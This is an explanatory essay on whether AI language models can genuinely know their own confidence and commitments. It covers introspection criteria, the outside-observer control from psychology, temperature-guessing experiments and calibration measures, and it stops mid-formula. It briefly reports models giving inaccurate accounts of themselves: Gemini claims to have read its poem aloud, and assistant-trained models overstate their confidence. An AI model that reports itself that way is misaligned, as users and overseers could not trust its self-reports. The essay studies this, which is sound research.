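# Whether AI systems can know their own uncertainties and commitments

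## Why a model's statements about itself need checking

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train such models further to serve as assistants. Assistants make statements about themselves as readily as about the world, including how sure they are of an answer, what they would do in some situation, and which commitments they will keep. A self-report is a statement that a system makes about its own beliefs, confidence, intentions or behaviour. Users rely on self-reports when they decide whether to look something up, and developers would like to rely on them for situations they cannot test in advance.

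A model's fluency in describing its uncertainties and commitments is not evidence that it knows them. Its training text contains many sentences in which people say how sure they are, and it can produce similar ones whether or not they correspond to anything inside it. The important question is whether a self-report draws on a self-model, meaning information about this particular system that the system uses to report, predict or regulate its own states or behaviour. We can ask this without deciding whether any model is conscious. Even human introspection is disputed. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some scholars tie introspection closely to consciousness, while others think it is an elaborate illusion.

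### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a user asks a model when the railway station in a small town opened. The model answers 1874 and adds, "I am about 80% sure, and I will stand by that unless you show me a source." The user says it was 1878 but gives no reason. A few messages later, the user pastes in a page from a local history that also gives 1878.

The answer that a station opened in 1874 expresses a belief, which is a first-order state, meaning a state about the world. The belief is correct if the station did open in 1874. Whether or not it is correct, the model has the belief if some state in the model functions as one, so that the model still answers 1874 when someone rephrases the question, and also infers that trains could have stopped there in 1876.

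"About 80% sure" reports a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The report is true if the model's credence in 1874 is near 0.8. The local history cannot refute the report, because an answer given a well-judged 80% credence still has a one in five chance of being wrong. A good track record does not establish that the report is true either. A model that is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% is calibrated, but it could achieve that by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street (2024) raise this worry in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, drawing on earlier machine-learning work.

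Keeling and Street describe three ways to measure a model's credence in a claim. Researchers can ask the model for a number. They can ask the same question 100 times and count the answers, so that 95 identical answers suggest a credence of about 95%. Or they can present the claim as true-or-false and read off the probability the model assigns to the word "True". The counting method's results depend on a setting called temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores by this number before turning them into probabilities. A model that splits 80 to 20 between two dates at temperature 1 will split about 94 to 6 at temperature 0.5 and 67 to 33 at temperature 2, with no change in what it has learned. Keeling and Street suggest fixing the temperature at its training value, usually 1, but they still doubt that any of the three methods reliably tracks a credence. They consider it plausible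 but unproven that language models have credences at all.

When a model writes "I will stand by that", it commits itself to a claim or a stated intention, which its later statements and acts can honour or breach. Whether it keeps its word is settled by what it does when the user objects, not by anything inside the model at the moment of writing.

The same words are also a prediction that the model will keep to 1874 if the user merely insists, and will reconsider if a source turns up. (Strictly, "unless" covers only the first half, though most readers will infer the second.) An experimenter can check whether the prediction is true by rerunning the conversation many times from the same point with different user replies.

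These claims can fail separately. If the model switches to 1878 as soon as the user objects, it breaks its commitment and its prediction turns out to be false. But 1878 may be the right date, and 80% may have been an accurate report of the model's confidence a minute earlier. If the model changes its answer only after the local history appears, it has done what it said it would, even if the local history is wrong.

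### Where a model's states can lie

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. The weights stay fixed during a conversation and are the same for every user. If the model learned 1874 from its training text, that number is stored in the weights. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, changes the weights.

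Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. If two dates are competing answers to a question, the activations in that conversation should reflect this, though those in the next may not. Researchers look for such signs with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. Some probes can distinguish true statements from false ones better than chance. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it states its confidence as "80%".

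The text in context is everything the model receives as input, including its own earlier replies. This text matters because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) accordingly writes the model as a function from a prompt to an answer, *f(p) → a*. Chat software hides this lack of memory by resubmitting the conversation each time. So when the user objects, the model receives the promise to stand by 1874 as text, much as it receives the objection.

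However, a standard model's activations at any position depend on its weights and the tokens up to that point, so the same text produces the same activations again. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) relies on this in its experiments. Whatever state lay behind the 80% is therefore still available in principle, as long as the full conversation stays in context. If the software shortens the conversation to a summary, the new text produces new activations.

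External memory is whatever the surrounding software stores outside the model and later puts back into the context, such as notes, summaries or database entries. A promise the model makes in one conversation is lost in the next unless something saved it. A developer could instead write new information into the weights by fine-tuning, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that this is too slow for most applications. A record is any trace of a system's past states or behaviour that it can later use, including transcripts, memory notes and training data made from the model's own outputs.

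### Three sources of a self-report

The figure "about 80%" could have come from general knowledge of how AI systems behave. The training text describes AI assistants, and developers add text describing the character they want, so a model can learn how an assistant typically talks about an obscure date. Self-reports that arise this way may be accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. If what Claude says about its character matches how it acts, that document could therefore have shaped both.

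A model can also learn to hedge from its training data. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview often answered questions about its own experiences with lines like "I genuinely don't know what I am". The essay *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes Anthropic's published report on the model, in which the company traced such lines with influence functions, a technique for estimating which training examples contributed to an output. The lines often traced back to data about the model's intended character, and specifically about uncertainty over model consciousness. The hedge may well be the right thing to say, but it is poor evidence that the model examined its own state and found it unclear.

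The model could also infer the number from a record of its own behaviour. Suppose the software keeps a log showing that eighty of the last hundred opening dates the model gave were right. "About 80% sure" is then a sensible conclusion. Unlike general knowledge, it is about this particular model, but anyone with the log could reach the same conclusion.

The stated confidence could instead come from access to the model's present internal states. Kumaran and colleagues found a possible example in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with public weights. A confidence signal was present at the line break directly after the answer, before any request for a confidence rating appeared in the text. When they moved activations from that position in a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same. In this case, the stated confidence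 depends on something that happened in the network while it was processing the answer.

Three models that each rely on a different one of these sources could all print "I am about 80% sure". Readers can't tell from that sentence which source each model used, but interventions might show it. If someone doctors the log, only the model that relies on the log should change its number. If someone alters the activations after the answer, only the model that reads them should change its number. If someone swaps in a question that looks just as obscure but whose answer the model has learned thoroughly, the model that reads its activations should change its number, while the other two should stay at 80%.

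In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model is drawing on its own internal state, because it can often infer the right answer from the input. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input, before the network had done any processing, predicted the labels about as well, so the models' success need not have come from access to their activations. Similarly, a model asked about a small town's railway station could lower its stated confidence because the words "small town" suggest a hard question, without registering anything about its own state.

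### The outside-observer control

Psychologists have found the same problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) examined whether people can report what caused their own judgments and choices. In one study, 81 students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name examples of various things, including a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. When asked why they had given those answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked directly about the pairs, about a third acknowledged an influence, but their reports were a poor guide to the pairs' actual effect. For some target words nobody reported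 an influence, and for others many more people reported one than the pairs had probably affected.

In another study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually all denied that it had influenced them.

Such stories show that people can be wrong about themselves, but not where the wrong answers come from. To find out, Nisbett and Wilson described the word-pair study to observers who had not taken part and asked how likely each pair was to affect each answer. The observers' guesses correlated positively with the students' reports about themselves, but both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. People inside and outside the experiment seemed to be applying the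 same mistaken common-sense theory of why a detergent comes to mind.

The 1977 paper also reports a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that measured this. Participants read the file of a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants then rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had swayed them. Observers, who saw no file, guessed how such details would sway someone.

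| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The figures are correlations. On liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports were close to worthless, and the observers did no better. On intelligence, both groups were very accurate, with participants at .94 and observers at .98. The participants' .94 is not evidence of self-knowledge, because strangers did just as well and everybody knows that good grades make an applicant seem clever. This result is instructive for anyone testing a machine, since .94 would look like excellent self-knowledge without the observers' figure. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter criterion for awareness, under which a report counts only if it is more accurate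 than what observers manage from a general description of the situation.

Their evidence has weaknesses. They picked situations where they expected people to go wrong, although they add that their own predictions about which details would matter were no better than their subjects'. Critics have objected that they never defined the mental processes people supposedly cannot report, and one reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that people did have access to them. They accepted that people know their current sensations, what they are attending to and, better than any observer, their plans and feelings, but denied that people have direct access to the processes that produce their judgments. By that distinction, "I am about 80% sure" reports a mental content, while "unless you show me a source" is a claim about what would change the speaker's mind, the kind of claim on which people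 did badly.

The comparison does not depend on how those disputes are resolved, and it is easy to apply to machines. It tests for privileged access, a way of learning about one's own states that an outsider with the same public evidence lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies it by having one model write a sentence and judge the temperature it was running at, while a different model judges that temperature from the same prompt and sentence. If the first model has privileged access, it should judge the temperature more accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) covered a broader range of behaviour and found that models' answers about themselves predicted their conduct no better than their answers about AI agents in general.

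In the railway station example, the control would be to give a second model the same question and conversation, and have it guess how often the first model is right about such dates and whether it will back down when the user insists. If the second model's guesses were as accurate as the first model's own, the user could have got the same information by asking the second model. The 80% would still be useful, because the user mostly wants to know whether to check the date.

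## What would make self-knowledge genuine

A model that predicts itself no better than an outside observer may still be right about itself. Philosophers disagree about whether that would count as self-knowledge even in people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026), most accept that people can learn about their own minds in some way that nobody else can use on them. They disagree about what that way is, and a minority deny that it exists. Four of their accounts matter here because an engineer would look for something different in a machine under each one.

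### Four accounts of self-knowledge

Inner-sense theorists treat introspection as perception directed inwards. David Armstrong (1968, chapter "Introspection") took mental states to be brain states and introspection to be the brain scanning itself. He held that the scan is separate from the state it scans, since a state could no more be aware of itself than a man could eat himself up. The state causes the scan, as a tree causes someone to see it. The scan can be wrong, so a frightened man may register his fear as anger. Armstrong also thought introspection was private only as a matter of fact, since we can imagine a telepath who perceives someone else's anger just as directly. William Lycan (quoted in HKU Philosophy course notes) similarly described "internal attention mechanisms" directed at lower-order mental states, though he offered this as a theory of consciousness.

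Armstrong also asked what it takes to be aware of anger *as* anger. Suppose a man lights a red lamp by pressing a button when, and only when, he is angry. This shows that he can tell two conditions apart, but not that he understands them as being angry and not being angry. For that, Armstrong thought, he must also be able to recognise angry behaviour in himself and others, and connect it with whatever makes him press the button. He might do so by putting his head in cold water whenever he presses the button, and at no other time.

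A machine with an inner sense would need a component that responds to its first-order states, and it would have to use that component's output as information about them. For example, if a model's first-order states support both 1874 and 1878 as the year a railway station opened, a separate component must detect the conflict, and the model must then use that component's output, perhaps by hedging or looking the date up.

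Sydney Shoemaker objected to the view that introspection is a kind of perception. Any perceptual ability can be missing, so on that view a perfectly rational creature could be "self-blind", with beliefs and pains but no ability to recognise them. It might sincerely say, "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is." Shoemaker thought no rational creature could be like that. Amy Kind replied that even if rational creatures can always know their own minds, they might do so by inner sense. The objection also has less force for machines. Even if self-blindness is absurd in a person, a language model could be self-blind if it answers questions about stations well but merely imitates reports of confidence.

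Other philosophers think people know themselves much as they know each other, by inference from what they do. Gilbert Ryle held in 1949 that the two kinds of knowledge differ at most in degree, because we are always present to observe our own behaviour. He thought people overhear their own silent monologues as they overhear other people's talk. In the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people likewise work out their attitudes partly from their own behaviour and its circumstances. Peter Carruthers proposed that people interpret themselves with the same "mindreading" system that evolved for understanding others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the process with Krista Lawlor's example of a woman who catches herself thinking "have another" beside her son's crib. She cannot tell from the words alone whether she wants another child. She imagines holding a newborn,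 notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she does.

To infer its own uncertainties and commitments, a machine needs evidence of its conduct and a general theory of how such systems behave. A language model can get the evidence from the transcript and the theory from its training text. If it writes out its reasoning before replying, it also has something like a silent monologue, which the user may never see.

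Richard Moran objected that someone who had to interpret their own behaviour to find out what they believed would be alienated from their beliefs. Defenders of the view that self-knowledge is inferential reply that people can also draw on their own feelings and inner speech, which they can't observe in others. That may explain why self-knowledge rarely feels like inference. This reply applies to a machine only if the machine has evidence about itself beyond the text that everyone can read.

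Gareth Evans pointed out that people often answer questions about their beliefs without examining themselves. When asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?", a person thinks about world politics. Philosophers call this transparency, because the person looks through the belief to what it is about. Alex Byrne turned it into a rule of inference: from *p*, conclude *I believe that p*. Although *p* does not imply that anybody believes *p*, anyone who follows the rule reaches a true conclusion, because they must believe a premise to infer anything from it. For example, someone who reasons from "The station opened in 1874" to "I believe that the station opened in 1874" is right about their belief even if the station opened in 1878.

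A language model can easily follow Byrne's rule by working out when the station opened and putting "I believe" in front of the answer. However, Byrne's guarantee holds only if the model believes what it writes, and a language model can also write a sentence because it suits a character. The rule is also better suited to beliefs than to degrees of confidence. It could produce "I believe it was 1874", but it is harder to see how it would produce "about 80%". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes doubts about extending the rule to beliefs that people hold with less than full confidence.

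In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (2011), Brie Gertler objects that the transparency method may create a belief instead of revealing one. Someone who has never thought about a third world war will form a view when asked, and will learn nothing about what they believed beforehand. Defenders can reply that they only meant to explain how people know what they believe now, and that people can know a new belief as well as an old one. The limitation is still a problem for a model that has to report what it believed ten messages ago, because reconsidering the question only gives its present answer.

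Moran agrees with Evans about what people do when someone asks what they believe, but he explains it as making up their minds. Gertler returned to the dispute in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018), which describes the complaint by Moran and others that rival accounts portray people as "mere observers of a passing cognitive show", when believing and intending are things people do, for reasons. Victoria McGeer adds that people predict their own conduct well because they can make the predictions come true.

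A machine would know itself in this way only if its answers responded to reasons and its conclusions governed what it did next. The statement "I will stand by that unless you show me a source" would then be true because the model held to it. If the model gives up its answer of 1874 as soon as someone objects without a source, it had not committed to that answer.

On Moran's account, people can answer "Do I believe it?" by weighing the reasons for it. It is hard to explain why their answer counts as knowledge. People know where their dog is only if their belief depends on where the dog is, whereas Moran's account concerns people's control over their own attitudes. Moran replies that nobody could think rationally without a right to assume that reasons shape their attitudes, and that this right entitles them to answer the question that way. That assumption is in doubt for a language model, so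 we would first have to test whether reasons shape its answers.

More than one of these accounts could be right, since people may use different methods for different states. For example, in the station sentence, transparency suits "1874", inner sense or inference seems necessary for "about 80% sure", and Moran's account best fits "I will stand by that".

### A model guesses its own temperature

Researchers who propose criteria for language models have mostly argued over inner sense and inference. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose the least demanding criterion in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this conception lightweight because the link doesn't have to be direct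 or private. A report can qualify even if the model worked it out by reading its own output.

Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which included reading the poem aloud several times, something it had no means of doing. The description was most likely an imitation of how human writers talk about their work, with no relevant causal connection to how the model had produced the poem.

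The other case concerns temperature. The software applies this randomness setting from outside the model and can change it for every conversation, so a model cannot have learned its current value in training. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. They asked for the sentence and the judgment in one response, partly to avoid the objection that no single subject persists across a conversation.

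Comsa and Shanahan describe a model that correctly inferred its sampling temperature from the style of a sentence it had written. They accept this as minimal introspection because the temperature had affected the style the model reasoned from. They chose their examples to illustrate a concept, though, and they note that the model sometimes got the temperature wrong.

Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald reject the criterion in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Suppose an experimenter takes a feverish man's temperature while he sleeps, then wakes him and shows him the thermometer. If he reads it and says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and his body temperature caused it, but few people would call that introspection. Song and colleagues also argue that introspection would be valuable because it could remove the need for external evaluators,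 and a model that reads its own output is doing an external evaluator's job.

"Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI" counts a process as introspection if it yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any method that uses the same amount of computing or less and is available to an outsider without special knowledge of the situation. The process need not be perfectly reliable. The definition compares the amount of computing each method requires, so a model gets no credit for running on better hardware.

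They then repeated the temperature experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model had to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567 runs per model. Across the whole temperature range, all four models nearly always answered HIGH after writing a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The wording of the request seems to have affected the models' answers far more than the temperature they were supposed to report.

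A second study applied the outside-observer control to sentences that the models had written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. A model might have had an advantage with its own sentences, because its activations carry its predictions of each next token and could show that the sampling software had picked unlikely ones. But the models showed no such advantage, and their judgments of both themselves and each other were no better than chance.

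The comparison was slightly unfair because the observers ran at temperature 0, while a model that reflected on a sentence in the same response wrote its verdict at the temperature it was judging. But a model that judged its own earlier sentences at temperature 0 did no better than one that judged another model's. On this evidence, a general ability to report temperature would also fail Comșa and Shanahan's criterion, which requires accuracy as well. We cannot conclude that Gemini Pro 1.0 was only lucky, because Comșa and Shanahan had chosen it for a style that varied more with temperature than its successor's, and Song and colleagues could no longer get access to it.

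Even if a model could do this reliably, the disagreement about definitions would remain. The model would meet Comșa and Shanahan's criterion, but Song and colleagues would still compare it to someone reading a thermometer and deny that it had genuine self-knowledge.

### What an outsider may use

Any requirement of privileged access depends on what an outside observer is allowed to use. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the observer only the model's input and output text. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if this observer cannot reliably recover the quantity but the model can, because the model's internal states encode it. Song and colleagues also let the observer run experiments, as long as these require no more computation than the model's own method.

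Suppose that a model, asked for a date in a town's history, answers 1874 in 80 of 100 attempts, and that in a single conversation it can accurately report how divided its answers would be. Someone with only the transcript could not find this out. Someone who can query the model could ask the question 100 times, but that takes far more computation than one report, so the report could still count as introspective under Song and colleagues' definition. It would not count if an outsider could guess the spread just as well from how obscure the town is.

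In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic instead restricts how a state may affect the model's description of it. He sets out four criteria. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, which means that a different internal state would have produced a different description. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already produced. This criterion excludes the temperature case. The description must also come from a metacognitive representation, which is a representation of the state itself.

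Lindsey explains the fourth criterion with a thought experiment. Researchers stimulate some neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies "love". The sentence is true, and the stimulated internal state caused it, but the model may not have registered any thought about love before producing the word. Asking whether the model notices any unexpected thought would be a better test, because the stimulation does not push it towards "yes". Lindsey used questions of this kind, and concedes that they give only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) credits his experiments, in which he planted concepts in models' activations, with demonstrating privileged access.

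Lindsey finds Song and colleagues' definition more compelling than Comșa and Shanahan's, and also discusses two others. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Their definition includes metacognitive representation but not grounding or internality. Felix Binder and colleagues define introspection as a system's access to facts about itself that do not follow from its training data alone. Lindsey considers this too weak, because a model could get such facts by reading its own output. He would also reserve "introspection" for access to internal states, and use "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge" for facts about what the model would do in some situation.

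Singh and colleagues require privileged access and second-order computation for genuine self-knowledge. A report meets the second requirement if it comes from second-order representations, such as "my answer was a guess". They add this requirement because every computation in a language model uses its activations, even one that nobody considers introspective, such as labelling a film review as positive. They draw a comparison with computer programs, which all use the values in their memory, though only a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. They are concerned with the inner-sense view, and they acknowledge that the inferential view is easier to satisfy.

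### A rule that prints a true sentence

Singh and colleagues use a hypothetical rule to show why privileged access is not enough for genuine self-knowledge. Suppose that tampering with a model's activations makes them larger overall. A rule that measures their size and prints "my activations were altered" whenever that size passes a well-placed threshold would detect tampering reliably, even when the input text gives no sign of it.

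The report is accurate and the tampering causes it, so it meets Comșa and Shanahan's criterion. It also meets Lindsey's requirements of accuracy, grounding and internality. Asking whether the model notices anything unexpected, as Lindsey does, would not expose the rule either, because someone could wire the same threshold to the word "yes".

Whether the rule counts as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition again depends on what the outsider can see. The rule beats anyone who sees only the text, but someone who can read the same activations could apply the same threshold with just as little computing. Song and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They mention a model with a shortcut to one neuron's value, which intuitively would not be introspecting, and suggest amending the definition to exclude such low-level states.

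Singh and colleagues' second requirement excludes the rule, or at least gives no reason to include it. The rule is like Armstrong's red lamp. It responds to a difference, and an engineer has attached a first-person sentence to it, but nothing in the rule uses the size of the numbers as a sign of tampering. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Saying that the strip represents temperature adds little unless some system uses the strip as a stand-in for temperature.

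Singh and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that would count for more. Researchers could make the activations large without tampering, or tamper without making them large, to see whether the model's report depends on the size or the tampering. They could check whether an internal signal that supposedly means "my processing is abnormal" also appears with other relevant kinds of abnormality. They could also test whether the model uses the signal in other ways, such as to hedge or correct itself, much as Armstrong's angry man reaches for the cold water. Singh and colleagues admit that none of this would be conclusive, partly because philosophers do not agree on what makes one state a representation of another.

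The table applies the criteria to the rule and to a hypothetical model that reliably infers its temperature from its own text. The models in Song and colleagues' study could not do this.

| Criterion | Temperature inferred from own text | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan: accurate, with a causal link | Met | Met |
| Song and colleagues: more reliable than a third party at equal or lower cost | Not met | Depends on whether the third party can read activations |
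| Aoki and colleagues: not recoverable from the text | Not met | Met |
| Lindsey: accuracy and grounding | Met | Met |
| Lindsey: internality | Not met | Met |
| Lindsey: metacognitive representation | Arguably met | Not met |
| Singh and colleagues: second-order computation | Arguably met | Not met |

Some entries are marked "arguably" because temperature is a software setting, not one of the model's representations. Still, a model that reasons "my sentence is wild, so my temperature is probably high" is using a concept of temperature. It could apply that concept to another model, and it connects the setting with its usual effects, which is close to what Armstrong required of the angry man. The model understands what it is reporting but learned it by a method anyone could use. The threshold rule detects a fact in a way that others can't, but doesn't represent it as a fact about itself.

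### A weaker and a stronger sense

In both cases the report is accurate and would have been different if the fact had been different, which is enough for genuine self-knowledge in a weaker sense. Gemini's story about reading its poem aloud fails this test because it is false. If a model copies a confidence figure from the way well-calibrated people talk, the figure fails the test even when it is right, because it would stay the same if the model's confidence changed.

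A record can satisfy the weaker sense. If a model bases its confidence on a log of the opening dates it has given, its confidence will drop from 80% to 60% when only 60 of the last 100 were right. A model could also produce a record for the purpose. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that it could answer the same question several times behind the scenes, measure how similar the answers are, and report more uncertainty the more they differ.

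Self-knowledge in the stronger sense also requires that the model have a way of learning about its own state that gives it an advantage over outsiders. The model must also represent that state and use the representation as information about itself. A record alone cannot provide the advantage, but the model could gain one by combining the record with something only its activations reveal.

The weaker sense is enough for a user who wants to know whether to check the date, and the log may even be the better guide. A developer who wants to learn about a state that has left no trace in any text needs the stronger sense. An experiment can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. If changing a model's actual reliability changes its stated confidence, that is evidence of self-knowledge in the weaker sense, even if an outside observer could have given the same figure. If the model also does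 better than a well-informed observer, it has met part of the stronger standard. The threshold rule could do that too, so showing that the model meets the rest requires evidence about how the network produces the report.

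## Knowing how uncertain one is

A model's stated confidence can be unhelpful in different ways. A model that gives a station's opening date and marks it "about 80% sure" is poorly calibrated if only half of the answers it marks that way are right. It may also be as likely to assign 80% to a wrong answer as to a right one, in which case the figure doesn't help the user decide which dates to check.

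### Calibration and sensitivity

A model has metacognitive sensitivity if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can have sensitivity or calibration without the other. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of a participant who assigns 100% to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. This participant has perfect sensitivity but poor calibration, since every response given 99% is wrong.

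A common measure of sensitivity is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score mixes sensitivity with calibration. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

*B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²*

Here *N* is the number of answers, *pᵢ* is the stated confidence in answer *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The table compares three imaginary systems that each answered ten questions and got five right.

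| System | Stated confidence | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% on every answer | Perfect | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 100% on the five right answers, 99% on the five wrong ones | Very poor | 1 | 0.49 |
| Graded | 80% on five answers, four of them right; 20% on the other five, one of them right | Perfect | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The flat system needs only its average score, which it could get from a log, and no information about any particular answer. The overconfident system has the worst Brier score, but a user who noticed that its "99%" answers were wrong could use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly. An outsider can often fix poor calibration by relabelling the numbers, but no relabelling could make the flat system's confidence informative. Sensitivity is therefore more interesting than calibration to anyone looking for self-knowledge.

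Sensitivity is hard to compare between systems, though, because it depends on how good they are at the task. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, consider someone who guesses at random on a two-choice task. Half of the guesses are right by luck, and the person could not work out which half by self-examination. Psychologists deal with this by using signal detection theory. They measure how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart by *d′*, the distance between the average internal evidence for each kind, in standard deviations. From *d′*, they can calculate how sensitive the person's confidence ratings would be if they used all of that evidence. They can also work backwards from the actual ratings to the *d′* that an ideal rater would have needed to produce them, which they call *meta-d′*. If *d′* is 2 and *meta-d′* is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which means that the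 ratings failed to use 30% of the available evidence.

Servajean and Servajean applied this measure to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They then rated their confidence. Every ratio was above 0.5 but below 1, so the models used much but not all of the available evidence when rating their confidence. GPT-5 was much better at the deleted-word task than the other two models, with more than twice the *d′* of either, but any advantage in judging its own answers, as measured by the ratio, was too small to be conclusive.

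The method requires a choice between two alternatives, so it does not suit open questions such as "When did the station open?". *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) therefore uses a different measure, but such results can be fragile. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the more accurate models were less efficient at judging themselves. After a correction for a bias related to answer length in the automatic answer-checker, that pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on another.

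### The first large study

Research on whether language models can judge their own answers goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right. This match, called calibration, got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", so good calibration between listed options did not mean that the models could judge each option on its own.

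Next, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, showed it that answer as a "proposed answer", and asked whether it was true or false. Answers the model rated more than 50% likely to be true were right far more often than its answers overall. However, they point out that this is still a question about the world. The model has no explicit way of telling that it wrote the answer.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained a model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". The model answered each trivia question 30 times, and the share of correct answers was the training target. After training only on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.62 on grade-school mathematics. P(IK) also changed with the context. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall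 of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

P(IK) could just be measuring how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models that were about equally capable but had learned from different text, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. On questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B got right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone got right, which general difficulty cannot explain. But the differences are only five to seven percentage points, so most of what P(IK) measured seems to have been common to both models.

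Most of these models had not yet had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated at first, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. Van Duijn and colleagues report that such training also worsened GPT-4's calibration, possibly because it tends to reward confident-sounding responses. Models that put their confidence into words mostly overstate it.

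### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what training of this kind teaches. They gave ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option.

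Researchers asked each of ten models to state how accurate it would be on each question. The correlation between these statements and actual accuracy was only 0.04. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of each model, together with a linear probe on its activations, to predict the original model's accuracy. On topics held out of training, the correlation rose to 0.73. The improvement appeared in all ten models, but some of it may come from the change in method, because the original models answered in words and the researchers read the trained models' predictions from the probe.

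A correlation of 0.73 does not tell us what the copies had learned to detect. Yax and colleagues compared two possibilities. The copies might have been tracking accuracy itself, or they might have been tracking output consistency, meaning how concentrated the original model's answers were, whether or not they were correct. They define consistency as

*consistency = 1 − H / log M*

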